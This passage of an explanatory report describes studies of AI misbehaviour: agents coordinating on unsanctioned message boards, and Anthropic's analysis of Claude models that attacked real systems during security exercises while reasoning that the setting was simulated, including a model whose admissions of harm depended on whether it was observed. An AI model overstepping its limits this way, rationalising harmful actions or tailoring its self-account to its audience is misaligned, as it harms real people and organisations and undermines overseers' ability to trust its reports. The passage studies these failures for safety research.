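It is unclear whether training produced these drives. OpenAI says agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so training may have rewarded this kind of cooperation. METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose, and METR could not query the main model involved. The natural test would be to give the same impossible tasks to checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

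Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises, after being told they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic at first accepted the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated, and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. After closer study, it attributed them to two faults in the models: *biased reasoning* (reading the evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue) and *recklessness* (continuing a task even when this could cause harm). It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment.

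Anthropic reached the new view partly by experiment. It restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence. When the edits made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so its stated belief was evidently not driving its behavior. Other models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that no one had authorized the attack.

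In follow-up questions, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm if Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. This suggests that the model's account of itself depends on the audience, which is hard to explain by recklessness alone. The finding does not, however, amount to concealment during the incident.

Mythos 5 also misbehaved in a test that deliberately gave it internet access, so a configuration error can't fully explain its misbehavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute.

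Part of the explanation may resemble that of the coin game. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that decides "this isn't real" is usually right during training. There, a rule against causing harm and a rule against causing harm *unless the setting looks artificial* can earn the same reward. The two rules lead to different behavior only when the model reaches a real system. Anthropic considers it possible that training has biased its models toward assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure, but it did not find a single root cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common as reinforcement learning went on, which counts against the idea that training was steadily rewarding them.

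Anthropic also compared two continuations of Mythos 5's training from the same midway checkpoint. One became the released model, and the other included more environments designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks in which only accepting failure earned a reward. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, the average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the other branch. Because both branches started with identical weights, the difference between them came from the later training.
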